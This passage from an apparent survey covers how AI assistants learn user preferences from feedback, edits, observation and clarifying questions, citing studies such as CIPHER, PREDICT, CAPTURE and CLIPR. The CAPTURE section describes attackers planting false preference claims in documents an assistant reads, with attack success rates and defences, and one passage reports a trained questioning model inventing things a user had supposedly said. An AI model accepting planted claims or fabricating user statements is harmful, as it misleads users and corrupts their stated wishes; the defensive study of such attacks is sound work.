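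In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found much more feedback when they labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS, a collection from a site where people compare chatbots. More than half of these messages contained feedback, and little of it was positive. Part of the difference comes from their definition, which counts a rephrased request or a request for missing information as negative feedback. Automatic sorting may also miss some feedback. When they had GPT-4o-mini look for feedback in the same conversations, it found only 36% of what the human readers had marked, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback. The human readers agreed with each other fairly well, scoring 0.70 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

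Users sometimes reward the wrong behavior. Liu and colleagues found users praising chatbots for going along with harmful requests, and Peng and colleagues found users complaining about correct refusals. Such complaints are rare but can do a lot of damage. Peng and colleagues corrected 572 of them in a dataset of about 186,000 reactions. The model they trained to score responses preferred a proper refusal in 90% of test cases with the corrections and 29% without them.

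With the corrections, their scoring model did well for one that needed no paid annotators. It scored 69.7% on a difficult test of whether style and length mislead a model, against 62.8% for the best conventional model. On an older and easier test it scored 86%, against 95% for the best conventional model. With the same amount of training data, models also did better when the reactions came from more users. Complaints pooled over many people therefore do contain information about quality.

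It is less clear that this information improves the chatbot's own responses. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite responses that users had complained about, given either the complaint or only the original request, and trained small models on the rewrites. Models trained on the rewrites that used the complaint did better on short questions in three of four comparisons, but worse on long, detailed requests in all four. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to supply what users left unsaid may follow explicit instructions less closely.

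Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the judging instead. They built test cases with a known right answer and found that revisions fixed the problem much more often when the model was given the user's feedback. But when the feedback was the only way to discover the problem, language models acting as judges often preferred the response that had not fixed it.

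Liu and colleagues' experiments partly support this explanation. On the LMSYS conversations, a scoring model given only the original request rated the complaint-based rewrite above the plain one 19% of the time. When it was also given the complaint, it did so 48% of the time. That is still no better than a tie, so biased judging probably explains only some of the disappointing results.

### Drafts the user never saw

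A log contains reactions only to drafts that the assistant showed. Suppose the assistant has written 1,000 emails, choosing at random which 900 to make short and which 100 to make long. The user gave a thumbs-up to 45 short drafts and 8 long ones. She approved 5% of the short drafts and 8% of the long ones, although by raw count she seems to prefer short drafts.

*Inverse propensity weighting* corrects for this by giving more weight to reactions to drafts the assistant rarely showed. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2025) gives the formula for recommenders. For the email assistant, it estimates how often the user would approve if the assistant chose drafts by a new rule $\pi$:

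$$\hat{V}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x_i)}{b_i}\,F_i.$$

The *propensity* $b_i$ is the probability with which the assistant originally chose draft $y_i$ for email $x_i$, and $\pi(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the new rule would choose it for the same email. If the new rule always writes long drafts, each short draft gets a weight of zero and each long one gets a weight of 1/0.1, or 10. The estimate is $8 \times 10 / 1{,}000$, or 8%, which is the correct value. The survey weights described earlier work the same way, but they correct for who answers.

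The estimate becomes unstable when propensities are small. If the assistant had written only one long draft in 1,000, its weight would be 1,000, and the estimate would be 100% if the user liked it and 0% if she didn't. Designers often cap the weights, which makes the estimate more stable but biases it. They also may not know the propensities. According to *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025), researchers commonly guess them from how popular each item is, and setting them well remains a major challenge.

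The Bayesian assistant doesn't need these weights. Its likelihoods already account for which draft it showed, so showing 900 short drafts and 100 long ones causes no bias if the likelihoods are right. Weighting is useful when designers don't want to assume a model of how the user reacts. Neither method helps with a kind of draft the assistant has never shown, unless the designers assume that her reactions to other drafts carry over to it.

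### Preferences that change

Bayes' rule as used so far also assumes that the user's preferences don't change. Suppose the assistant is 95% sure that she prefers short drafts, and that each month there is a 10% chance that she switches from one preference to the other. If she gives no new feedback, the assistant should be 86% sure after one month and only 62% sure after six.

The assistant should therefore give reactions less weight as they age, but at different rates for different preferences. A dislike of exclamation marks may last for years, while a wish for one-line replies may end with the week's deadline. If the assistant discounts every reaction quickly, it will keep forgetting the dislike of exclamation marks, but if it discounts them all slowly, it will go on writing one-line replies long after the deadline.

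### Preferences written in words

An assistant can keep a probability for each of two possible preferences, but preferences about writing involve tone, structure, greetings and more, in too many combinations to list. Some researchers therefore have a language model propose a written description of the user's preferences. This loses the explicit probabilities, but the user can read the description.

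CIPHER, the method Gao and colleagues developed in 2024, learns such descriptions from edits. When the user edits a draft substantially, a language model compares the two versions and writes down a preference that would explain the changes, such as "bullet points, brief". CIPHER stores this with a summary of the context. For the next document, it finds up to five similar contexts, merges their descriptions into one and adds the result to the instructions for the new draft. If the user changes little or nothing, CIPHER keeps the description it just used.

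Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on 200 documents for each of two tasks, with GPT-4 playing the user. Compared with an assistant that learned nothing, CIPHER reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. Keeping track of context mattered for summaries, where assistants that used a single description of the user's preferences for every kind of document produced drafts that needed more editing than those of the assistant that learned nothing.

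The descriptions were less accurate than these savings suggest. Gao and colleagues checked whether each one resembled the true preference for that kind of email more than the preferences for the three other kinds. The version of CIPHER that needed the least editing passed this check only 36% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Another version passed 49% of the time but needed 50% more editing. Real people took part only in small checks on the summaries. Three of them edited some outputs, but they followed a preference the researchers had given them, so this did not test whether CIPHER could discover their own preferences.

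*PREDICT* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2024) tries to make the descriptions more precise. The user writes her own email from the same notes instead of editing a draft, because a draft would influence her. The assistant writes a version using its current description and compares it with hers. If they differ, it revises the description and tries again, up to three times. It also splits the description into parts, such as "use emojis" and "write in conditional sentences". A language model scores each part against the user's earlier writing, from −2 (strong contradiction) to +2 (strong support), and PREDICT drops any part that averages below 0.25. It needs at least two examples before dropping a part, so one odd email can't remove a correct preference.

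GPT-4o simulated the users in this experiment too. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues measured success on a scale where 0 is an assistant with no information about the user and 100 is one that has the user's true preferences. PREDICT scored 41 points higher than CIPHER on the writing tasks. They also tested a stripped-down version of PREDICT, which was essentially CIPHER with PREDICT's instructions to the language model. The full method beat this version by only about 9 points on average across all their tasks, so most of the improvement over CIPHER seems to have come from better instructions.

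Showing the language model the user's earlier emails, with no description, worked as well as PREDICT on emails and better on summaries. Examples conveyed a format, such as a screenplay, better than descriptions did, but were worse at conveying tone. Combining the two gave the best results, both here and in a follow-up, *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025), though the combined text was about fourteen times as long as the description alone. A user can also correct a wrong line in a short description far more easily than she can find a misleading email among her old ones.

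### Assistants that offer help unasked

An assistant that interrupts its user has to learn both when she wants help and how she likes it. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* assumes that people judge interruptions on the same five points but differ in what they want on each: timing, which parts of life matter most, how much the assistant may do without asking, tone, and fit with the situation. To teach its assistant the general pattern, the paper used GPT-4.1 to play 1,000 people going through a week of activities and reacting to suggestions. According to simulated users, the assistant chose correctly between speaking and staying silent 82% of the time after training, up from 14%.

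To adapt the assistant to its owner, the designers adjust its *activations*, the numbers the model computes internally as it produces a response. When the owner rejects a suggestion and writes what she would have preferred, the assistant runs both texts through the model. For each of the five points, it subtracts the average activations for rejected texts from the average for preferred ones. This gives a direction $v_k$ that leads from what she dislikes towards what she wants. In later responses, the assistant shifts the model's activations $h$ along these directions:

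$$h' = h + \sum_{k=1}^{5} \alpha_k v_k.$$

The strength $\alpha_k$ grows each time she is dissatisfied with point $k$ and decays when no recent feedback supports it, so old complaints lose their effect.

The assistant treats both ignored and rejected suggestions as signs of dissatisfaction. Treating an ignored suggestion this way is more reasonable for an interruption than for an email draft, but the owner may have been in another room. The decay and an upper limit on $\alpha_k$ keep such misreadings from building up as they did in the example of the ten long drafts.

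The evidence that this adaptation works is weak so far. In simulation, it improved timing in unfamiliar activities by 10 percentage points over the general model, but the difference was not statistically significant. The scores also depended on which language model simulated the user. Timing was right 88% of the time with GPT-4.1, which had also produced the training data, but 55% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 40% with Llama 3.1.

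Thirty-four people then compared pairs of responses and chose the personalised one 62% of the time. The assistant had personalised these responses to simulated people, so the result doesn't show that it had worked out what any participant wanted. The same people also gave feedback over ten interactions. Those whose assistant adapted reported more trust and satisfaction than those whose assistant did not, but each of the three groups had only about eleven people.

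*Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes Coco, a desktop assistant that learns from what its user does on screen. Coco watches her work and decides every few seconds whether to offer help. It counts an offer as right if she accepts it and wrong if she dismisses it. If Coco learned only from these reactions, each dismissal would make it offer help less often and so get fewer reactions, and it might never learn that she would have welcomed help.

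Coco therefore also looks back at moments when it stayed silent. If the user then repeated the same operation many times, got stuck or asked an AI for help, Coco records a missed opportunity. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that these are guesses about what the user wanted. A wrong guess leads to an unwanted offer, which the user can dismiss, giving Coco a chance to correct the guess. A language model on the user's own computer then turns the mistakes into written rules. After two days with one of the researchers, Coco had learned that it was often good to offer help when a "TODO" was visible. By the fifth day, it offered help when the researcher was filling in a TODO and stayed silent when the researcher was only scrolling past one.

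Shao and colleagues first tested Coco on recorded computer sessions, with a language model deciding when each of four imaginary users would want help. They used the F1 score, which is high only if users want most of the assistant's offers and the assistant catches most of the moments when they need help. Across three underlying models, learning raised the best average F1 from 0.12–0.19 to 0.35–0.48. Learning also did better than giving the same models the true description of each user, which scored 0.27–0.39. Even with a correct description of a preference, the assistant still has to work out what it means at a particular moment.

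Most of the improvement came from users who wanted a lot of help. With the best-scoring model, F1 rose from 0.14 to 0.81 for a user eager for help but stayed at 0.39 for one who wanted help only when stuck. The rate of offers of help when none was needed rose from 5% to 25%.

Ten real people then used Coco for a week, and its average F1 rose from 0.199 to 0.515. Shao and colleagues calculated F1 from users' thumbs-ups, their dismissals and the requests they made while Coco was silent. The rise is the best evidence here that an assistant can learn from its own user's reactions in everyday work. But there was no comparison group, and the score would also rise if people stopped asking Coco for help, because each request counts as a missed opportunity.

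### When several explanations fit

More reactions don't always settle what a person wants. If two candidate preferences give the same probability to every reaction in the log, Bayes' rule never changes the odds between them. Suppose a user liked a set of email drafts that were all short and informal. She may like short emails or informal ones, and a thousand more drafts of the same kind would not show which. Showing her a short, formal draft or asking her could settle it.

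The same problem arises in estimating how satisfied people are. Suppose 1,000 responses get 10 thumbs-ups and 20 thumbs-downs. We would expect these counts if half the users were satisfied and 2% of satisfied users and 4% of dissatisfied ones clicked. We would also expect them if 80% were satisfied and 1.25% of satisfied users and 10% of dissatisfied ones clicked.

Morandi and Viswanathan showed that statistical corrections for this problem fail without outside information. In tests with simulated feedback, such corrections missed the true satisfaction rate by 22 to 33 percentage points. Adding rough information about how often people click each button reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points. They say operators can get this information from the feedback itself, but the ratio of thumbs-downs to thumbs-ups depends on both quality and people's readiness to click, so an operator would probably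 need at least a small survey to separate the two.

Sometimes the ambiguity is harmless. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues give the example of "use hashtags for emphasis" and "write in the style of a tweet", which can produce much the same text. The ambiguity becomes a problem when the explanations call for different actions later.

Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, study a case where the difference is serious. Suppose the email assistant has recorded that the user wants detailed emails to clients, and then reads the sentence "Keep client emails to one line." The wording alone doesn't show whether she has changed her mind, wants this for one project only, or is joking after an especially long draft, or whether someone else planted the sentence in a document that the assistant opened.

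A simple assistant might decide by checking how recently the user confirmed the old preference and whether the new claim came from her or from a document. Hossain and colleagues proved a limit on any rule that uses only these two signs. Let $e_1$ be the share of planted claims it accepts and $e_2$ the share of genuine changes it rejects. Against the most effective attacker,

$$e_1 + e_2 \geq 1 - \delta,$$

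where $\delta$ measures how far genuine and planted claims still differ on these signs after the attacker has made them as similar as possible. It runs from 0, when they look identical, to 1, when the rule can always tell them apart. If $\delta$ is 0.3, a rule that accepts only 10% of planted claims must reject at least 60% of genuine changes.

CAPTURE uses the whole history instead. A language model extracts each claim about the user, along with its scope and how long it seems to apply. A second model then chooses among six actions: keep the old preference, add a new one, restrict the old one to a particular setting, replace it, quarantine the claim, or ask the user. A quarantined claim can't affect any response, and CAPTURE deletes it after about 14 days if no new evidence supports it. CAPTURE asks the user when the choice of action is too uncertain, at most about once every twelve interactions.

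It also stores lasting traits, preferences tied to a setting, and passing goals separately. Before a learned adjustment, confidence halves in about 69 days for a lasting trait, a week for a preference tied to a setting, and a day and a half for a passing goal. Replacing a lasting trait takes repeated evidence, so one sentence can't overturn it.

Hossain and colleagues tested CAPTURE on 480 simulated histories and compared it with simpler methods, including a standard neural network trained on the same labelled examples.

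| Method | Planted claims that succeeded | Same, when the attacker adapts to the defence | Genuine changes followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour recent statements | 51.6% | not tested | 85.7% |
| Accept only what arrives through the user | 20.0% | 22.1% | 74.1% |
| Standard network, same training | 15.9% | 27.9% | 82.1% |
| CAPTURE | 11.5% | 24.7% | 83.5% |

Checking the source works well unless the user pastes in a passage that contains a planted claim. When that happened, the method that accepts only what arrives through the user let 43.6% of attacks succeed, compared with 17.5% for CAPTURE. But attackers who could study CAPTURE's trained model more than doubled their overall success, which made CAPTURE no safer than checking the source. Its remaining advantage was that it followed genuine changes better. The standard network came close to CAPTURE on most measures, so much of the benefit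 seems to come from training on labelled examples of genuine and planted claims.

Hossain and colleagues also collected two to three weeks of real conversations from 40 people, added planted claims and replayed the histories through each system. Judges compared each system's responses with those of an assistant that had no memory of the user. CAPTURE won these comparisons 4.5 percentage points more often than a method that replaces an old preference whenever a new claim contradicts it. Its lead on the simulated histories was 5.4 points. When CAPTURE asked a question during the replay, it always received a correct, stored answer. Real answers are less reliable, so its lead could be smaller in everyday use.

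## What does asking gain, and what does it cost the user?

Asking a question can settle what past reactions leave unclear, such as whether a user likes short emails or informal ones. But an assistant can think of dozens of questions and most users will answer only a few, so it needs a way to choose the questions that would teach it the most.

### Choosing the next question

A common method starts from the candidate preferences and probabilities that an assistant keeps when it learns from reactions. For each question it could ask, the assistant works out what it would believe after each possible answer. It then asks the question that should leave it least uncertain. The usual measure of uncertainty is *entropy*, in bits:

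$$H(\theta) = -\sum_{\theta} P(\theta)\log_2 P(\theta).$$

Entropy is 0 when the assistant is sure of one candidate, 1 when two candidates are equally likely and 2 when four are. The *expected information gain* of a question $q$ is the average amount by which the answer $a$ should reduce the entropy:

$$IG(q) = H(\theta) - \sum_{a} P(a \mid q)\,H(\theta \mid q, a).$$

Suppose the email assistant assigns an 80% probability to a user preferring short emails and a 50% probability to her preferring formal ones. It has four candidates: short and formal (40%), short and informal (40%), long and formal (10%), and long and informal (10%). Their entropy is 1.72 bits. If the assistant asks about length, either answer leaves two equally likely candidates, so the entropy falls to 1 bit and the gain is 0.72 bits. If it asks about tone, either answer leaves two candidates with probabilities of 80% and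 20%. Their entropy is 0.72 bits, so the gain is 1 bit, and the assistant should ask about tone.

She says she likes informal emails. The assistant updates its probabilities with Bayes' rule, as it would after she reacted to a draft, and the probability that she wants short, informal emails rises to 80%. It could ask about length next and resolve the remaining 0.72 bits of uncertainty. It stops asking when it has used up its allowance of questions or when one candidate is probable enough. Whether the second question is worth her time also depends on how much a wrong draft would bother her, which information gain doesn't measure.

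This calculation assumes that she answers correctly. If she finds it hard to say what tone she likes and answers wrongly 20% of the time, the gain from asking about tone drops from 1 bit to 0.28 bits, and length becomes the better first question. An assistant that ignores such errors will tend to pick questions that look informative but people can't answer well.

Language models can supply the questions. Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis (2023), in *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning*, gave GPT-4 a list of ten similar products, such as phone cases, one of which the shopper wanted. GPT-4 proposed eight yes-or-no questions and judged which products fitted each answer. The system asked the question with the lowest expected entropy. With ten equally likely products, a question that splits them evenly gains 1 bit of information, compared with an average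 of 0.47 bits for a question that picks out a single product.

Over 150 shopping tasks, this system did better after three questions than GPT-4 did after four questions it chose itself. But GPT-4 also simulated the shopper, and its answers probably matched its own judgements about the products more closely than a real shopper's answers would.

### Asking someone new

Information gain depends on the probabilities the assistant starts with. At a cold start, when the assistant has no data about the user, these have to come from other people. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a physical therapist and a patient who both ask a chatbot how to treat lower back pain. The therapist wants anatomical detail and the patient wants plain advice, but neither is likely to say so unless asked.

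Their method, CAPE, learns from the complete preference profiles of earlier users. These show, for instance, that people who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too. CAPE summarises what it knows about a new user as a list of numbers $z$, and predicts how much she wants each feature $c$ of a response:

$$v_c = \beta_c^{\top} z + \epsilon.$$

The weights $\beta_c$ come from the earlier users, and $\epsilon$ is random error. Each answer changes $z$, and with it the predictions for features that CAPE never asks about. CAPE can choose its questions by their expected information gain about $z$. It may therefore ask about conversational tone, which is related to humour and formality, before a feature it is less sure about but whose answer wouldn't help predict any others.

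In one of their examples, two simulated users ask why someone might walk to work instead of driving. CAPE first asks both whether they want a conversational tone. The first user strongly does and the second strongly doesn't, so CAPE next asks her about humour and him about formal definitions. After five questions it has found each user's three main preferences. A language model that Bose and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning asked both users the same five questions, and found one of the first user's preferences and none of the second's.

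They tested CAPE on four kinds of problem, with up to 50 simulated users for each problem. On their scale, 0 is a response written with no information about the user and 100 is one written with knowledge of her true preferences.

| Method | Medical | Mathematics | Social | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average preferences, no questions | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, five questions | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 |
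| CAPE, five questions | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 |

Averaged over the four kinds of problem, CAPE scored 80.8 and reinforcement learning 68.5. Assuming that every user has average preferences, which requires no questions, scored 75.5. This assumption beat reinforcement learning on three of the four kinds of problem, and CAPE scored only about five points higher after asking five questions.

Choosing the questions well mattered even less. Five chosen questions closed 24% of the gap between average preferences and a perfect profile, compared with 21% for five random ones, so choosing them saved the user about one question. Most of CAPE's success therefore comes from its data about other people. Designers need complete profiles of earlier users to use either CAPE or the average.

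The simulated users also answered more consistently than real people would. In a separate test with more talkative simulated users, the model trained by reinforcement learning began making up things the user had supposedly said earlier. The simulated user accepted these claims, though a real person might well have objected.

### Open questions and reusable rules

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) tested questioning on 388 people. In its approach, called generative active task elicitation (GATE), GPT-4 reads the conversation so far and writes the next question, without a list of candidates or a calculation of information gain. A reader who says she likes tennis articles may follow the professional circuit or may want to improve her serve, and her answer to a follow-up question can show which.

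Each person spent up to five minutes with one method on one task. The tasks were to predict which news articles the person would like, when the person thought it acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses the person thought were valid. The email task tests people's beliefs rather than their preferences. Some people answered open-ended questions, some answered yes-or-no questions, and some judged examples that GPT-4 had made up. Others wrote about their preferences without being asked any questions or, for the news task, labelled existing articles.

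Afterwards, each participant judged new cases. Li and colleagues measured how much probability GPT-4 assigned to the participant's actual judgements, and how quickly it rose during the five minutes. Open-ended questions did better than written descriptions on articles and email addresses, and about as well on stealing bread. People found answering questions no more mentally demanding than writing a description, and often less.

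The evidence is weaker for email addresses, where only the made-up examples did significantly better than a model that knew nothing about the person. Each method had 20 to 30 people per task, so the study could easily have missed smaller differences. The questions do not seem to have changed people's minds, since those who had talked to GPT-4 judged the new cases much as the others did.

GATE keeps the whole conversation and rereads it before each decision. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) presents CLIPR, a method for household and kitchen assistants that turns the conversation into a short list of rules. CLIPR starts with some example requests, such as "Get me something to drink with my sandwich", and the options for each, such as iced green tea, water and coffee. A language model looks for differences between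 the options that the user has not yet talked about, and asks about them. It stops when it judges that it has enough information or reaches its limit.

In one conversation, CLIPR asked whether the user liked drinks with a meal hot or cold. He said "Cold, always" and also mentioned that he avoided caffeine after 2 pm. Two of the rules it wrote were "Always serve drinks cold" and "Avoid caffeinated drinks after lunch; morning is fine." Both differ slightly from what he said. The first applies his answer about meals to all drinks, which could get him an iced coffee at breakfast. The second moves his caffeine cutoff from 2 pm to lunchtime. He can spot these changes in a short list of rules, but he would have to think of breakfast to notice the first.

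CLIPR keeps checking the rules after the conversation. As the user accepts or rejects its decisions, it records its accuracy on each batch. It considers asking another question if the latest accuracy is unusually low:

$$\mu - \text{accuracy} > \alpha\sigma,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of its accuracy so far and $\alpha$ sets how large a drop it tolerates. If the answer leads to new rules, CLIPR adopts them only if they do at least as well as the old ones on decisions that the user has already judged. One confused answer therefore can't easily spoil a good set of rules. CLIPR uses feedback to decide when to ask, so it combines asking with learning from reactions.

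Thirty people aged 18 to 30 tried CLIPR, GATE and CIPHER, which learns from a user's corrections. CLIPR and GATE could ask up to five questions at the start. On 14 kitchen decisions like those in the examples, CLIPR chose what the person wanted 84.0% of the time, GATE 69.5% and CIPHER 61.4%. On 41 less familiar decisions, the scores were 87.3%, 85.3% and 80.5%, and CLIPR's lead over GATE was no longer significant.

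CLIPR led GATE by about two of the 14 familiar decisions, which is weak evidence for writing rules down. The comparison with CIPHER suggests that a few early questions can help more than corrections alone, but Gao and colleagues built CIPHER for text edits, and it had to be adapted to choices between actions. Participants rated CLIPR as less effort and less frustrating than GATE or CIPHER, and 29 of the 30 agreed that its rules described their preferences accurately.

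### Time and effort

How much effort a question takes to answer depends on its form and on who is answering. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) studied ten adults with partial or complete paralysis that limited the use of their arms. The participants watched videos of a robot fetching things in a kitchen and gave their preferences about how fast it should move, how close it should come and how often it should announce its actions. Each person tried three methods of giving these preferences, in varying order.

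People filling in the questionnaire picked a level for each setting in seven situations, which took 4 minutes 10 seconds on average. Free comments, spoken or typed, took 6 minutes 16 seconds and ranged from 4 to 226 words. In the third method, people saw two versions of the robot's behaviour at a time and chose the better one. They had made about 41 comparisons after 30 minutes, when Shankar and colleagues stopped them to prevent extreme fatigue. At that rate, comparing all 153 pairs would have taken almost two hours.

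Participants rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard measure of mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Free comments scored better than paired comparisons on all six. They took two minutes longer than the questionnaire, but people found them less demanding mentally and physically and thought they had done better. Average effort and frustration were slightly higher for free comments than for the questionnaire because of one person who had just finished the exhausting paired comparisons. Without that person, both were lower.

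With ten people, the small differences between free comments and the questionnaire could easily be due to chance. The result for paired comparisons is much clearer, but it applies only to asking about every pair. Shankar and colleagues argue that even methods that choose the most informative pairs would be too demanding for people with severe impairments, but they did not test one.

Shankar and colleagues showed that free comments can produce usable instructions. A language model turned each person's comments into a default and exceptions. For example, the robot might keep a medium distance from someone but stay further away when approaching from the side. The participants mostly thought the resulting settings suited them, and three occupational therapists judged them safe. The study didn't compare these settings with the ones people chose on the questionnaire, so it is unclear whether the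 extra two minutes led to better settings.

An offer of help also takes the user's attention, even when the assistant doesn't phrase it as a question. In *ProAgent*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built an assistant for smart glasses that uses sound, movement, location and video to decide when to help. As the wearer nears a bus stop, for example, it can show when the next bus will arrive. They warn that frequent or unnecessary help soon becomes intrusive. The existing language models they adapted to the job offered unneeded help and missed moments when people needed it.

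In ProAgent's user study, 85% of the 20 participants were satisfied with the assistant and willing to use it in daily life. People can therefore welcome help they didn't request, but their satisfaction is only a rough guide to how much attention the help took. What the assistant offers probably matters a good deal. The wearer can use a bus time at a glance, but she learns nothing from "Can I help?" and has to think of an answer.

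### Questions can make people check less

People don't always notice the downsides of being asked a question. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how clarifying questions affect how carefully people check a chatbot's answer. The study recruited 180 people to use a chatbot for everyday decisions. The chatbot asked half of them two clarifying questions before answering, and answered the other half straight away.

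The six scenarios were buying earbuds, installing a smart lock, planning a trip to New York, finding an apartment, buying a car and arranging a group dinner. Each person did three of them. Every scenario had three parts, each with a fixed requirement and an open preference. In the smart lock scenario, for instance, the user needed the lock installed within a week but could choose whether to install it herself or have someone else do it.

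Each person received one correct answer and two that each broke one requirement. For example, someone who said she would install the lock herself might be recommended a lock she could install but that would take two weeks to arrive, missing her deadline. In the group that got questions, one wrong answer broke a requirement the chatbot had asked about, and the other broke the one it had not asked about. People could find the errors by comparing each answer with the list of requirements, which stayed on the screen.

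| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing an answer | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Agreement that the chatbot understood their needs (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Felt need to double-check (out of 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

The review times exclude the time people spent answering the questions, so the whole task may not have been any faster. People who were asked questions also reviewed correct answers faster, so the difference did not come only from time spent on errors. They were more satisfied with the chatbot too, but both groups rated their trust in it about the same.

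When the chatbot asked questions, people requested something better suited to their tastes after 11% of answers, down from 19%, because the chatbot had already taken those tastes into account. People became more willing to accept both correct and faulty answers, but no worse at telling them apart. They accepted correct answers 22 percentage points more often than faulty ones without questions, and 24 points more often with them.

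Whether asking questions helps users depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. In the experiment, two-thirds of the answers were faulty. If only 100 in 1,000 were faulty and people behaved as they did in the experiment, asking questions would lead them to accept about 135 more correct answers and 13 more faulty ones. That may be worthwhile for a restaurant booking but not for a medicine.

The increase in acceptance came mostly from answers with an error in a part the chatbot had asked about. People accepted 60% of these answers, compared with 43% when the error was in the other part and 39% among people who were asked no questions. People were also less likely to point out an error in a part they had been asked about (23% compared with 37%).

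Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. In conversation, a matter is usually settled once someone answers a question and sees the other person act on the answer, so people may feel no need to look at it again. Or the part may look right to them because it follows their own choice. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because the group that wasn't asked questions received answers based on randomly chosen preferences, and some people in it may have spent longer reviewing those answers because they suited them less. The distinction may not matter much to designers, since a useful clarifying question normally has both effects.

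On average, users rated the questions about 8 out of 10 for usefulness, and only 17% thought that answering them took much extra effort. The harm from asking in this study was in the errors users let through, which these ratings alone would not have revealed.

Participants did not have to live with their choices, and people spending their own money might check more carefully. People might also do worse when errors are harder to find. In a pilot with 21 people, six found a broken requirement and only one found a factual error. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a chatbot should run extra checks on the parts it has asked about, or prompt users to compare the answer with their requirements, but they have not tested either idea.

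### Questions people cannot answer yet

All these methods assume that the user has an answer to give, but *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) argues that users often don't. A first-time hiker buying boots can state her size and budget, but she can't say how deep the treads should be if she has never heard that tread depth affects which ground is safe to walk on.

Saracay and colleagues borrow three categories of product features from economics. Buyers can state a preference about a *search feature*, such as price, as soon as someone asks. They need to see some options before they know what they like in an *experience feature*, and they need an explanation before they can judge a *credence feature*, such as the difference between two technical fabrics. A feature's category can vary from person to person.

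In the study, 25 people imagined shopping for a sweater and answered questions about ten of its features. Everyone asked for examples or an explanation at least once. People could state a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. These results show that people could then answer, but not that they would have been happy with the sweater.

The researchers then built COSHOP, a test in which a language model acts as a shopping assistant for simulated buyers of clothes, films and books. Each buyer has a target, an item that a real person bought or rated highly. She starts out aware of only a few of her preferences and becomes aware of others only if the assistant asks, shows or explains, depending on the feature. After up to five turns of conversation, the assistant recommends five items. The buyer picks one using only the preferences she has formed by then,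 and the assistant succeeds if she picks the target.

When buyers had to learn what they wanted, none of the five models tested succeeded more than 56% of the time on any type of product. Averaged over the three types, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when it received the buyer's full preferences at the start, but only 27.6% when it had to talk to her. GPT-5.2 succeeded 57.0% of the time with buyers who could answer any question and 27.7% with buyers who had to learn first. These results show that skill at searching a catalogue is not enough when the buyer doesn't yet know what she wants, though newer models may do better.

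The models mostly asked questions. GPT-5.2 typically asked nine per conversation, and a fifth of them only confirmed what the buyer had already said. In a typical conversation, none of the models explained a technical feature without being asked. Buyers sometimes failed to recognise the right item when the assistant recommended it. With clothes, GPT-5.2 recommended the right item 65% of the time, but buyers chose it only 56% of the time.

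COSHOP probably makes questions look less useful than they are. Saracay and colleagues used buying records to assign features to categories, checking whether a person chose a feature more often than expected from its share of the catalogue. As a result, every simulated clothes buyer has to see examples before she can say whether she wants something waterproof, and every simulated reader needs an explanation before she can name an author she would like. Most real people could answer both questions right away. The sweater study is better evidence that some questions come too early, though it was small.

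If people form preferences by looking at options, an assistant can show them some and invite criticism, a method called *example-critiquing*. *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* (Viappiani, Faltings and Pu, 2006) argues that this avoids forcing people to answer questions about preferences they don't have. It gives the example of a student who wants an unfurnished home close to the university. A housing website asks whether she wants a room, a studio or an apartment. She doesn't mind, but apartments are usually unfurnished, so she says "apartment". The website then ranks an apartment 14 minutes away above an unfurnished studio five minutes away, which she would have liked best.

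Their own tool let students state any preferences, showed some homes and let them add or change preferences in response. If it had shown only the best matches, a student who had mentioned only low rent would have seen the cheapest rooms and might never have thought about distance. Viappiani and colleagues therefore included *suggestions*, homes that would become the best match if the student had a preference she had not yet mentioned.

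For each home, the tool estimates the chance that this would happen. Let $P_i$ be the chance that she has an unstated preference about attribute $i$, and $\delta_i$ the chance that such a preference would put the home ahead of everything now ranked above it. If the attributes are independent, the chance that at least one of them would do so is

$$p = 1 - \prod_i (1 - P_i\,\delta_i).$$

The unfurnished studio costs 600 francs a month and ranks below two cheaper furnished rooms. Viappiani and colleagues set $P_i$ to 0.5 for every attribute, and $\delta_i$ is 0.5 for the type of home, 0.2 for distance and 0.5 for furniture, so $p = 1 - 0.75 \times 0.9 \times 0.75$, or 49%. For the second-cheapest room, which is 32 minutes away and would move to the top only if she wanted to live further out, $p$ is 12.5%. The tool would therefore suggest the studio, and seeing it might prompt her to say that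 she would pay more to live nearby.

Forty students tested the tool on real housing offers. One version showed six best matches, and the other showed three best matches and three suggestions. Afterwards, each student looked through all 100 homes and named the best one. A search counted as accurate if the student had chosen that home while using the tool.

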